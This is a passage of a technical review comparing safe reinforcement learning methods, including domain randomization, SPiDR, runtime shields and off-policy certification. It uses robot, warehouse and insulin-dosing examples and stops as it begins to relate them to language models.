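In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, κ was 0.6 and the first margin was a very cautious 8 metres. The first quantile was 1.31 metres, which gave a new margin of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update the margin was about 1 metre, and the drone made faster progress towards its goal. The researchers' proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3, so it does not cover this simulation. The test also showed no safety advantage, since even the methods without the extra term avoided every collision, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

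The extra term mattered more in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it. Without the term, the predicted region contained the pedestrian's whole path in almost none of the early runs, though the target was 90%. Coverage recovered only once the car's behaviour settled. Adding the term kept coverage at the target throughout. The 2026 paper applies the same idea to barrier controllers, and bounds the shift by analysing how much the system's path can change when the margin changes.

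Another way to bound the shift is to divide the possible inputs into regions and calibrate each one separately, as *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) does. The bound within a region depends on the region's diameter and on how quickly the error distribution can change with the input. Smaller regions tighten this bound but leave fewer calibration cases in each. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead recalibrates repeatedly until the controller and the other agents' behaviour stop changing. This can find a consistent margin, but convergence alone does not limit the failures that occur before it is reached.

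Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the designer choose the size of the shift. They start with a policy π₀ that already meets the risk limit and restrict a more ambitious policy π to

π_β(a|x) ∝ min(π(a|x), β π₀(a|x)).

A larger β lets the system move further from the safe policy. Because the designer has both policies, they can calculate the ratio between their action probabilities instead of estimating it. If no action is more than five times as likely as under the safe policy, failures are at most five times as common, so a safe policy that fails in 1% of cases guarantees a failure rate of at most 5%. Prinster and colleagues can often allow more freedom than this bound does, because they weight the safe policy's recorded outcomes by the ratio. They raise β step by step and stop before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the unseen case, exceeds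 the risk limit.

They tested the method on a small language model that proposed sequences in simulated molecule design. Without control, the share of unusable proposals rose above 80%. The method kept this share in check, and moderate limits slightly improved the best design found, probably because fewer trials were wasted. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. The guarantee also allows a small excess risk that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced. The guarantee covers only changes in the policy's own actions, so it would not protect a robot using this method if the floor became wet.

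## What domain randomization shows about training for unknown conditions

Calibration needs recorded errors, but a policy trained in a simulator has none from the real system before its first run there. Robotics researchers often try to build in a margin during training instead. In domain randomization, they train one policy across many simulators with different physical parameters, so that it might also work on a real system whose exact parameters they don't know.

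The engineer chooses which parameters to vary, such as friction and mass, and sets a range for each. At the start of each training run, a program picks a random value from every range and simulates a system with those values. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over the runs. The policy usually does not receive the values, so the algorithm has to find behaviour that works across the ranges.

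The first successes were in vision. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) credits Sadeghi and Levine, who in 2016 flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained entirely on synthetic images. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated scenes with random textures and lighting, and it located real objects. Peng and colleagues (2018) varied the physics instead of the images, and their robot arm learned to push a real puck to a target. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using a program that automatically widened each randomization range once the policy performed well at the edge of that range. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that use software tools.

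### Reward transfers better than safety

These successes were in task performance, where a small decline matters less than it does for a limit. A robot that works 10% more slowly on an unfamiliar floor still does most of its job, but a robot whose cost in training was right at its budget will exceed that budget if the cost rises at all.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, measured reward and cost in a simulated task where an agent must reach targets while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 10. They tested the policies in 64 new environments, where most parameters varied more widely than in training. The policy trained with domain randomization transferred well as measured by average reward, which rose from 61 in training to 83 in the new environments. But its average cost rose from 9.6 to 35.9.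 A policy trained without randomization had a cost of 29.6, so randomization did not reduce the violation.

### Why an average over simulators is not enough

Domain randomization usually applies the cost budget to the average over all simulators. Suppose the warehouse robot trains in two simulators, one with a dry floor and one with a wet floor. The cost is the number of steps per run that the robot spends too close to someone, and the budget is 10. The robot can learn either of two policies:

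| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Cost on dry floor | Cost on wet floor | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Slow | 24 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Both policies meet the budget on average, so training selects the fast one. If the real floor is wet, its cost is 18, almost twice the budget, even though one of the simulators matched the real warehouse exactly. Requiring the policy to meet the budget in each simulator would have selected the slow policy.

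A less strict remedy is to give bad outcomes more weight. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) does this with a method called RAMU, which needs only one simulator. After each step, RAMU creates five altered versions of the result by changing the movement in each state variable by up to 20%. It estimates the future cost of each version and averages the estimates with weights of 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from worst to best. For two outcomes, the same formula would give the worse one a weight of 77%. The fast policy would then have a weighted cost of about 14, which is over the budget, and the slow policy about 7.

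They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, changing one parameter of the simulation after training. The rewards and costs below are relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning:

| Training method | Policies within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization of the parameter that changed | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
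| Domain randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomization helped a lot when the researchers varied the right parameter and hardly at all when they varied another. RAMU did better without knowing which parameter would change. Most of its benefit came from the altered versions rather than the unequal weights, since weighting all five equally still kept 74% of policies within the limit. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) instead proposes training against worst-case changes. That method earned slightly less reward than RAMU and raised the share to 87%, which still left about one policy in eight breaking its limit.

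### A counterexample with nearly perfect simulators

A policy that meets the budget in every simulator can still exceed it in reality if all the simulators differ slightly from reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves that this can happen with domain randomization however small the difference is.

In their counterexample, an agent chooses once between two actions and then stays in one of two states forever. The first state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, while the second gives neither. The table shows the chance that each action leads to the costly state, where ε is a small positive number:

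| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 + 2ε |
| Safer | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε |

Suppose ε is 0.01 and each later step counts 1% less than the one before, so the discount factor γ is 0.99. Reaching the costly state adds a total cost of 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. The budget is 99 × 0.51 = 50.49. The riskier action earns more reward and has a simulated cost of exactly 50.49, so training selects it. Its real cost is 99 × 0.52 = 51.48, which exceeds the budget. The safer action has a real cost of 50.49, which is within the budget.

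The violation here is only 2%, and it shrinks with ε. The counterexample therefore shows that accurate simulators do not guarantee safety, but it does not show that they lead to large violations. A small error is enough to violate the constraint because the optimizer had used the whole budget.

### How SPiDR sets the margin

SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It is based on a bound on the real cost of a policy:

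real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch.

Here L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. The mismatch for a state and action is the average distance that the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. The bound averages this mismatch over the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes in simulation, using weights that decrease with each step and add up to one.

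In the counterexample, the two final states are one unit apart and have future costs of 100 and 0, so L is 100. The simulators are wrong only about the first step. The mismatch there is 0.01 and the step has a weight of 0.01, so the average mismatch is 0.0001. The extra term is 0.99 × 100 / 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.99, which is exactly the difference between the simulated and real costs.

The designer can keep the right-hand side of the bound within the budget by adding a penalty to the cost of each step. A constant penalty of p per step adds p/(1 − γ) to the total discounted cost, so the penalty that matches the bound is γL × mismatch. The paper's formula divides this by 1 − γ again, which makes the penalty 100 times too large when γ is 0.99. The safety theorem still holds, because a larger penalty makes the constraint stricter. But in the counterexample, the paper's formula gives a penalty of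 99 and rules out both actions. The corrected penalty of 0.99 raises the riskier action's cost to 51.48, which is over the budget, and the safer action's to 50.49, which just meets it.

The error has little practical effect, because nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces the whole penalty with an estimate based on how much the simulators disagree:

1. Run the policy in a simulator with random parameters.
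2. At each step, give the current state and action to n other simulators and record the next state that each predicts.
3. Calculate the variance of each state variable across these predictions, and add the variances to get the disagreement v.
4. Replace the cost c of the step with c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Train the policy to keep the average total of these penalized costs within the original budget.

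This tightens the constraint more where the simulators disagree more. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was almost upright and the cart pushed hard, because small differences then have large effects.

### Results on real and simulated robots

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on two real robots. One was a small remote-controlled car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its area, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The other was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range, because its legs can then hit each other.

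In five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, SPiDR kept the average cost within the budget. Plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR's added caution did not noticeably reduce performance. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount from simulation for both methods. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than plain randomization, because the policy trained with plain randomization drove too fast and often overshot the target.

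RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison was uneven because RAMU used its default settings and trained in a single simulator. As and colleagues suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomization might help. Still, the result shows that a method can do well in simulated benchmarks and fail on a real robot.

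The researchers also tried lowering the budget during training. A training budget of 7.5 reduced the cost on the real car, but not to within the original limit. A budget of zero also failed to bring the cost within that limit, and the learning algorithm could not meet a zero budget even in simulation. A lower budget requires the same extra caution in every state, including those where the simulators are accurate.

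SPiDR kept the cost within the budget in all six simulated tasks, while plain randomization and training in a single simulator never did. In three of these tasks, the researchers varied the number of simulators, from 1 to 128, used to measure disagreement. With eight or more, the cost stayed within the budget in all three. Using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

Han and Feng's tests were less favourable to SPiDR. In their hazard-avoidance task, it reduced the cost from 35.9 with plain randomization to 11.2, still slightly over the budget of 10, and earned about half as much reward. In a driving task with a budget of 20, it reduced the cost from 21.6 to 18.5. Han and Feng trained SPiDR with much wider ranges than its developers had used, and compared it with their own method. Their figures are averages over many environments, so a policy within the budget on average may have exceeded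 it in some of them.

SPiDR's first run on a real robot is safe only if λ is large enough. As and colleagues first choose λ so that the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost. On the real robot, they then start with a high λ and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The published performance therefore depends partly on real trials, although they found that the first trial was safe when λ started high enough.

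### When all the simulators share a mistake

SPiDR assumes that simulators' predictions differ most where they are least accurate. As and colleagues tested this by comparing the penalty with the difference between training and test costs. On average, the penalty was larger in all six simulated tasks, though only slightly in one. Since λ scales the penalty, this result partly reflects how they chose λ.

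Five of the tasks also changed at least one parameter that had stayed fixed in training. In the sixth, a simulated version of the car task, every training simulator left out the forces between the tires and the ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the budget there, probably because fast driving increases both the disagreement between simulators and the effect of the missing forces, so penalizing the disagreement also reduced that effect. Plain domain randomization still broke the limit even after the researchers widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

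The assumption fails when an omission matters in states where the simulators' predictions agree. Suppose the warehouse robot trains with loads from 10 to 50 kilograms, but always on a dry floor. When friction limits the braking, the stopping distance does not depend on mass, so every simulator predicts 0.19 metres and the penalty for braking is zero whatever the value of λ. On a wet floor the robot needs 0.76 metres to stop. The penalty would discourage hard acceleration, where mass does matter, but adding more simulators that vary only the load would never reveal the braking error.

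The counterexample has the same problem, because its simulators are all identical. SPiDR still measures some variance, since each simulator samples the next state at random. This variance is 0.2499 for the riskier action and 0.25 for the safer one, so SPiDR would penalize the safer action slightly more.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mismatch is at most a constant times the disagreement plus two error terms, only one of which shrinks as the number of simulators grows. The proof assumes that reality is close to the average of the simulators and that their predictions always vary by some minimum amount. The first assumption can fail on the wet floor, and the second fails for the identical stopping distances.

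Shared omissions are common. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that most robot simulators treat links and joints as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate under load. Varying the mass of a rigid link does not make it bend. *Physical AI* points out that automatic widening has the same weakness, since it changes only the parameters an engineer has selected.

### The price of wide ranges

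An engineer who is unsure of a parameter may give it a very wide range. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) studied the drawbacks of wide ranges using a small race car on a track 17 metres long and one metre wide. They multiplied parameters by random factors with a standard deviation of up to 10% and tested each policy over 20 laps.

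Varying only the friction more widely in training made the laps slower but kept the car closer to the track, as a safety margin should. Varying all the car's parameters made the laps slower still, and the car left the track by more than when only friction varied. Czechmanowski and colleagues explain that their policy had no memory, so it could not work out how the car was behaving and needed one way of driving that suited every car in the range. Moderate randomization was still useful, and their best policy beat an expert human driver's fastest lap by 0.286 seconds.

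Measuring a parameter can be better than widening its range. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) supports measuring first, at least for parameters that data can identify. A range centred on a bad estimate can also miss the true value. In one of the paper's simulated experiments, the estimate was 1 and the range was 0.5 to 1.5, or 50% either way, but the true value was 2. The results do not cover errors such as unmodelled friction, delays and contact, which the paper describes as the main problem on real robots and the one for which wide ranges should help most.

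### Ranges fitted to real data

Offline domain randomization combines measurement and variation. The engineer first records how the real system moves, then fits a distribution of simulator parameters to the recordings and trains the policy on that distribution. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that uses a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. It chooses the values that maximize

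the sum over recorded steps of log E[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)],

where P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ assigns to the recorded next state s′, and E is the average over the fitted distribution. The best fit makes the recorded movements as likely as possible.

They prove that, as data grows, μ converges to the true parameters and Σ to zero. For comparison, they cite a bound on the reward lost with uniform ranges, which grows in proportion to M³ log(MH) for M clearly distinct simulators and runs of H steps. Doubling the number of simulators therefore makes the bound more than eight times as large. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists a further result, that domain randomization makes the best possible use of large amounts of data in linear systems. These results concern parameters and reward rather than cost limits.

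Fickinger and colleagues assume that the real system is one of the simulators and that the data can distinguish it from the others. If every simulator leaves something out, more data may narrow the distribution around the wrong parameters. If the warehouse robot's data all come from a dry floor, the distribution will concentrate on a friction coefficient near 0.6 as the engineer collects more data, and the policy will train less for a wet floor.

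### Adapting after transfer

A policy can also train on a wide range of simulated conditions and then adapt to the real system. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm in varied simulations and then continued training on the real arm. For this second stage, they lowered the cost limit to a tenth of its earlier value to leave room for mistakes during learning. They also penalized changes to the neural network weights that had mattered most in simulation, so that the policy would not forget how to handle other conditions.

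In a reaching task, policies that adapted only to increase reward learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit the joint limits. Policies that also adapted to reduce cost stayed within the stricter limit on average, sometimes by moving more slowly or by not approaching a target near a joint limit. Without the penalty on changing important weights, they did well on the current target but worse on the others.

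In a grasping task, the full method raised the success rate on the real arm from 20% to 60% and eliminated the collisions and joint-limit violations in the final test. The researchers trained only five policies, so the increase may mean three successes instead of one. The adaptation also took 100 practice runs with the object in a single position.

Han and Feng change the policy's level of caution instead of its network weights. Their policy uses its recent experience to estimate what kind of environment it is in. While this estimate is poor, the policy judges each action by the worst part of the range of predicted costs. As the estimate improves, it includes more of the range and becomes less cautious. In the hazard-avoidance task, this kept the average cost at 8.9, within the budget of 10, and earned slightly more reward than SPiDR.

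Both methods assume that the real conditions lie within the training ranges. Han and Feng's driving test broke this assumption, since the brakes had 50% to 100% of their normal force in training but 20% to 50% in the test. The average cost was still 16.8, within the budget of 20. However, Josifovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect when conditions have left the training ranges. Han and Feng's method also assumes that conditions stay the same after deployment. If the road suddenly turned icy after the policy had relaxed, the method could not detect the change. Han and Feng leave detecting such changes to future work.

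## Constraints trained into a policy compared with checks around it

Domain randomization builds the margin into the policy, and nothing else checks the policy's actions during use. A runtime shield keeps the margin in a separate component, so engineers can add it to a trained policy. Kwon and colleagues tested the same policies with and without a shield on their simulated diabetes patients.

### Eight algorithms and one training patient

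Every five minutes, each policy recommends an insulin dose and a meal size, either of which can be zero. The patients fell into nine groups: children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without a pump. Each policy trained on a single patient, and the researchers then tested it for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in the same group. The table gives the average share of time that glucose stayed in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO):

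| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

The targets were more than 80% of time in the healthy range and a score below 5 on a risk index that penalizes low glucose more than high. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the unseen ones. PCPO had already failed in training, so its small improvement is not evidence that it generalizes well.

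In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning needs safety checks while the policy is in use. The benchmark supports this for policies trained on one patient, a setup they chose because data on real patients are scarce. But nothing in that training rewards learning a margin for other patients. They did not test policies trained across many patients, so the results do not show how well a margin learned that way would hold.

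### The shield's theorem

The shield uses a neural network to forecast glucose for the next two hours. The network combines several learned patterns of glucose change, using weights fitted to the patient's data. At each decision, the shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size and forecasts the result. It penalizes an action if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL at any point, although the clinical limit is 70. It also penalizes an action if the forecast rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180.

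Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about the lower margin. Let B(t) be the true glucose level after an action and F(t) the forecast. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never too high by more than ε:

F(t) − B(t) ≤ ε at every time t in the next two hours.

If the shield permits only actions with F(t) ≥ 70 + ε throughout, then

B(t) ≥ F(t) − ε ≥ 70.

For a permitted action, the probability of low glucose is therefore at most α. The condition is one-sided because a forecast that is too low can make the shield reject a safe action but cannot make it permit one that leads to low glucose. Reversing the signs gives the same result for high glucose.

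The proof covers one action at a time. An unsafe action passes only if its forecast is more than ε too high, so each passes with probability at most α. But if the shield screens 20 unsafe candidates, the probability that at least one passes could be as high as 20α. This is another case of an optimizer finding the permissive errors in a learned boundary.

The probability is also per decision, and a week contains 2,016 decisions. With α = 1%, the theorem would allow an average of about 20 decisions a week to lead to low glucose.

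### Whether 10 mg/dL is enough

Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice the forecast's root-mean-square error of 4.42 mg/dL. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, a forecast for any one moment would have about a 1.2% chance of being more than 10 mg/dL too high.

However, the theorem concerns the largest overestimate across the 24 steps of a two-hour forecast. If the errors were independent, about 25% of forecasts would contain at least one overestimate above 10 mg/dL. Successive errors tend to be similar, so the true figure is probably lower, but the root-mean-square error alone is not enough to calculate it. The researchers could have estimated α directly by recording the largest overestimate in each of many forecasts.

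The forecasts were also much less accurate for unseen patients. The mean absolute error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main accuracy test, but between 8.1 and 30.0 mg/dL in the nine groups of unseen patients. It exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five groups. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

Children with type 1 diabetes had the largest error, 30.0 mg/dL. If their errors were normally distributed around zero, a forecast for a single moment would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 40% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would require a margin of about 62 mg/dL. The forecast would then have to stay above 132 mg/dL to prevent low glucose and below 118 mg/dL to prevent high glucose, so no action could pass. Distribution shift can therefore affect the shield as well as the policy, and the margin has to cover the shield's errors under the new conditions.

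### What the shield improved

The shield still helped most of the policies. The researchers compared it with a simpler shield that follows fixed rules, such as blocking insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. These are the results for two of the algorithms on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes:

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in healthy range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
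|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events but led to many more high ones. The rules react to the current reading, but insulin and food take time to act. A large correction for high glucose can overshoot, which triggers a rescue meal and sends glucose up again. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in control theory, where a filter can make a stable system oscillate or settle in the wrong place. Chen, Mestres and colleagues reduce the problem by optimizing the controller and the filter together.

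The predictive shield's largest gains came in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in the healthy range rose by 14.2 percentage points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO. Gains were less consistent without a pump, where glucose became more variable for three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute the added variability to rescue meals. Six of the eight algorithms still had low-glucose rates between 8.9% and 14.0%. The shield does not screen every decision or completely block the actions it flags, so these rates are not estimates of α.

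The shield makes flagged actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. The penalty multiplies an action's relative probability by e⁻⁵, e⁻¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁵, depending on the setting. Suppose a policy chooses between one flagged action and one permitted action. If it gives the flagged action a probability of 90%, the mildest penalty reduces this to about 6%. If the probability starts at 99.9%, the same penalty reduces it only to 87%.

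The shield depends on the policy to propose reasonable alternatives. With PCPO, time in the healthy range barely changed in type 1 diabetes, from 34.6% to 34.9%. A shield that replaces the action outright would depend less on the policy, but it would need its own safe action.

### Where the shield stops forecasting

When glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield stops using its forecasts. Small amounts of noise in this range had made it overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending rescue meals. The 80 mg/dL test also could not distinguish between actions in this range, because the lowest point of each forecast includes the current level, which is already below 80. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule promotes rescue carbohydrates and blocks insulin.

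The theorem does not apply between 60 and 80 mg/dL because the shield screens nothing there. The shield's margin helps keep patients out of this range but does not help them inside it. A patient at 75 mg/dL is only 5 mg/dL above the clinical limit and depends mainly on the trained policy, whose failures on new patients were the reason for adding a shield. A few simple rules still apply, including a limit on insulin doses and a rule in the simulator that refuses insulin below 70 mg/dL.

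### Using the filter in training

Some researchers use a safety filter only during training, to teach the policy the limit. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy in simulation with a filter based on a control barrier function. At each step, the filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible to make it safe, and the reward favors proposed actions that need no correction. Running without the filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, the trained policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail.

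Yang and colleagues remove the filter because filters often solve an optimization problem at every control step, while a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. They also warn that a policy that always runs behind a filter may never learn the constraint itself, so it may have no safety margin of its own if the filter fails.

The safety proof covers only the filtered system used in training. Once the filter is removed, the safety margin is whatever the neural network has learned, and the network's robustness to new conditions depends on domain randomization.

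Other methods combine trained constraints with outside checks. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections and the filter can still intervene. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) train the policy to avoid actions with high long-term costs, but argue that this alone cannot ensure safety under distribution shift. They add a shield that estimates the current dynamics from recent movements and uses conformal prediction to set its margin. Unlike the fixed 10 mg/dL margin, this one can grow when the forecasts get worse. In simulated robot tasks, the combination balanced reward and safety better than earlier methods and generalized to unseen dynamics.

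### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

A policy that will run without a shield needs some other evidence that it is safe. Running it in the real environment could provide that evidence, but the trial itself might be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid this danger with a method called Dejavu. It starts with a policy that already runs safely and tests each new policy, trained in simulation, on data the old one collected.

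The test uses importance weighting, which counts a recorded run more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to take the same actions. The weight after step t is

w_t = the product, over all steps i up to t, of π_new(a_i | s_i) / π_old(a_i | s_i),

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. The new policy's expected cost equals the average, over the old policy's runs, of

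the sum over steps of γ^t w_t c_t,

where c_t is the cost of step t and γ is the discount factor. The calculation does not need a model of the environment, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot takes a corner either fast, at an average cost of 10, or slowly, at an average cost of 1. The old policy goes fast 20% of the time, so its expected cost is 2.8. The new policy would go fast 40% of the time. The fast runs therefore get a weight of 2 and the slow ones 0.75, and the weighted average is 0.2 × 2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 4.6. If the budget is 4, the engineer can reject the new policy before running it.

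The weights can become extreme over many steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of 50 recorded actions, the weight of that run is about 117. Dejavu therefore penalizes new policies during training for differing from the old one, and it caps the weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments.

An average from a limited number of runs may also be too low by chance, so Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound. It does this with a betting procedure. Let Y be the weighted cost of one run and m the cost limit, both scaled so that Y lies between 0 and 1. Starting from a capital of 1, the procedure bets on each run that the cost will be below the limit, and multiplies the capital by

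1 + λ(m − Y),

where the stake λ is a non-negative number chosen before the run's cost is known. If the new policy's true expected cost is at or above the limit, these bets do not make money on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Dejavu promotes the new policy, meaning that it replaces the old one, when the capital reaches this level. The bound holds for every number of runs at once, so engineers can check it after each batch and stop as soon as the policy passes.

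### An error budget for unlimited updates

Tangri and Calliess allow a total chance of error of 7.5% across all promotions and divide it into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. If every test were allowed 7.5%, the summed bound would exceed 100% after 14 tests and guarantee nothing. Each policy in use gets one share to cover all the candidates tested against it. The first candidate gets part of that share, and the rest is reserved for later candidates. In the first test, α is 1.875%, so the capital must grow about 53-fold.

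When a candidate passes, its allowance carries over to the next candidate's tests. This does not raise the total risk, because the guarantee only limits the chance of a first unsafe promotion, and a safe promotion uses up none of that chance. If every candidate passes, α rises towards 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero. When a candidate fails, the next one can reuse its data.

Including another 2.5% for the chance that the starting policy was unsafe, the probability that Dejavu ever deploys an unsafe policy is at most 10%. A policy is "unsafe" here if its expected total cost exceeds the budget, so the guarantee covers only the average cost.

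A new policy needs a safety margin to pass, although Dejavu does not prescribe one. The number of runs required depends on the gap between the policy's expected cost and the limit. When random variation in the weighted costs dominates, halving this gap requires about four times as many runs. A policy exactly at the limit could pass only by chance.

### Dejavu's experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks: running under a speed limit, reaching a goal without entering hazards, and crossing a frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic and used a second simulator with different dynamics in place of the real environment. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

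Dejavu met its safety guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI, an earlier testing method, also stayed safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. CPO, trained directly in the stand-in environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the safety limit. SPiDR stayed within the limit only after the researchers tuned its penalty in the stand-in environment, and it earned less reward than Dejavu.

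Twenty repetitions are a weak test of a 10% guarantee. If the true rate of unsafe deployment were 20%, an experiment of this size would still show two or fewer failures about one time in five. Dejavu also used an average of 9.57 million steps of data in the running task, which is about 11 days of continuous operation for a robot that acts ten times a second.

Some of the method's assumptions did not hold exactly. The guarantee requires that the cap never lowers a weight, because lowering a weight makes the new policy look safer than it is. The average weight would be 1 without capping, but in the experiments it was 0.80 for running, 0.92 for reaching the goal and 0.98 for crossing the lake. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the estimated cost could be up to 20 too low, and the limit was only 5. This is a worst case, but because of it the evidence for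 safety in that task comes from the measured costs rather than the theorem.

The proof also requires the following:

- The cost of each step has a known maximum.
- Nobody uses the current policy's test data to train or choose the candidates.
- The recorded runs are independent and start from the same distribution of states.
- The dynamics of the real environment never change.

Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously and that their dynamics change over time. Dejavu protects against simulator errors, which affect only how much data a test needs, but not against later changes in the real environment. If all the recorded runs took place on a dry floor, Dejavu could certify a faster robot that becomes unsafe when the floor is wet.

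### What each approach needs in use

A policy with a constraint trained into it can run without a second model or extra computing time, but someone has to show in advance that its margin is large enough for the conditions it will meet. With Dejavu, this requires a safe earlier policy, many runs in the real environment and conditions that stay the same. For a new diabetes patient, none of these may be available. Data from other patients would not substitute, because the weights correct for differences between policies but not between patients.

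A shield can work with a policy that nobody has certified for the new conditions, but its forecasts must remain accurate throughout its use. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most shields assume the relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom true. Its method estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and permits only behaviour that is safe in the worst case within those ranges. This accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but the samples must still come from the environment where the shield will operate.

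The shield also needs computing time and a safe alternative to any action it rejects. On the diabetes benchmark, the predictive shield increased the running time for CPO from 11 to 346 seconds. That may be acceptable for decisions five minutes apart but not for a robot that has to keep its balance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a backup policy to provide the alternative. Its shield permits an action only if the predicted states stay safe and lead to a region from which the backup policy can keep the system safe.

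Finally, a shield helps only if the system carries out its decisions. Kwon and colleagues tested this with patients who followed only half of the recommendations. The shield still increased PPO-Lag's time in the healthy range by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 when patients followed all of them. However, the researchers chose the penalty that gave the best result at each level of compliance, which favours the shield.

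## How far the control results carry over to language models

The robots, trucks and insulin programs described so far have limits that engineers can state in physical units, but a language model's behavioural limits have no such units. These limits are kinds of action or output that developers train the model to avoid, such as helping with a weapon or changing files outside its task. Like the limit in Achiam and colleagues' circle task, they are usually internalized constraints, held in the network's weights. The control results apply to them only if the terms in those results have counterparts in a language model and the assumptions hold for those counterparts.

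### Matching the terms

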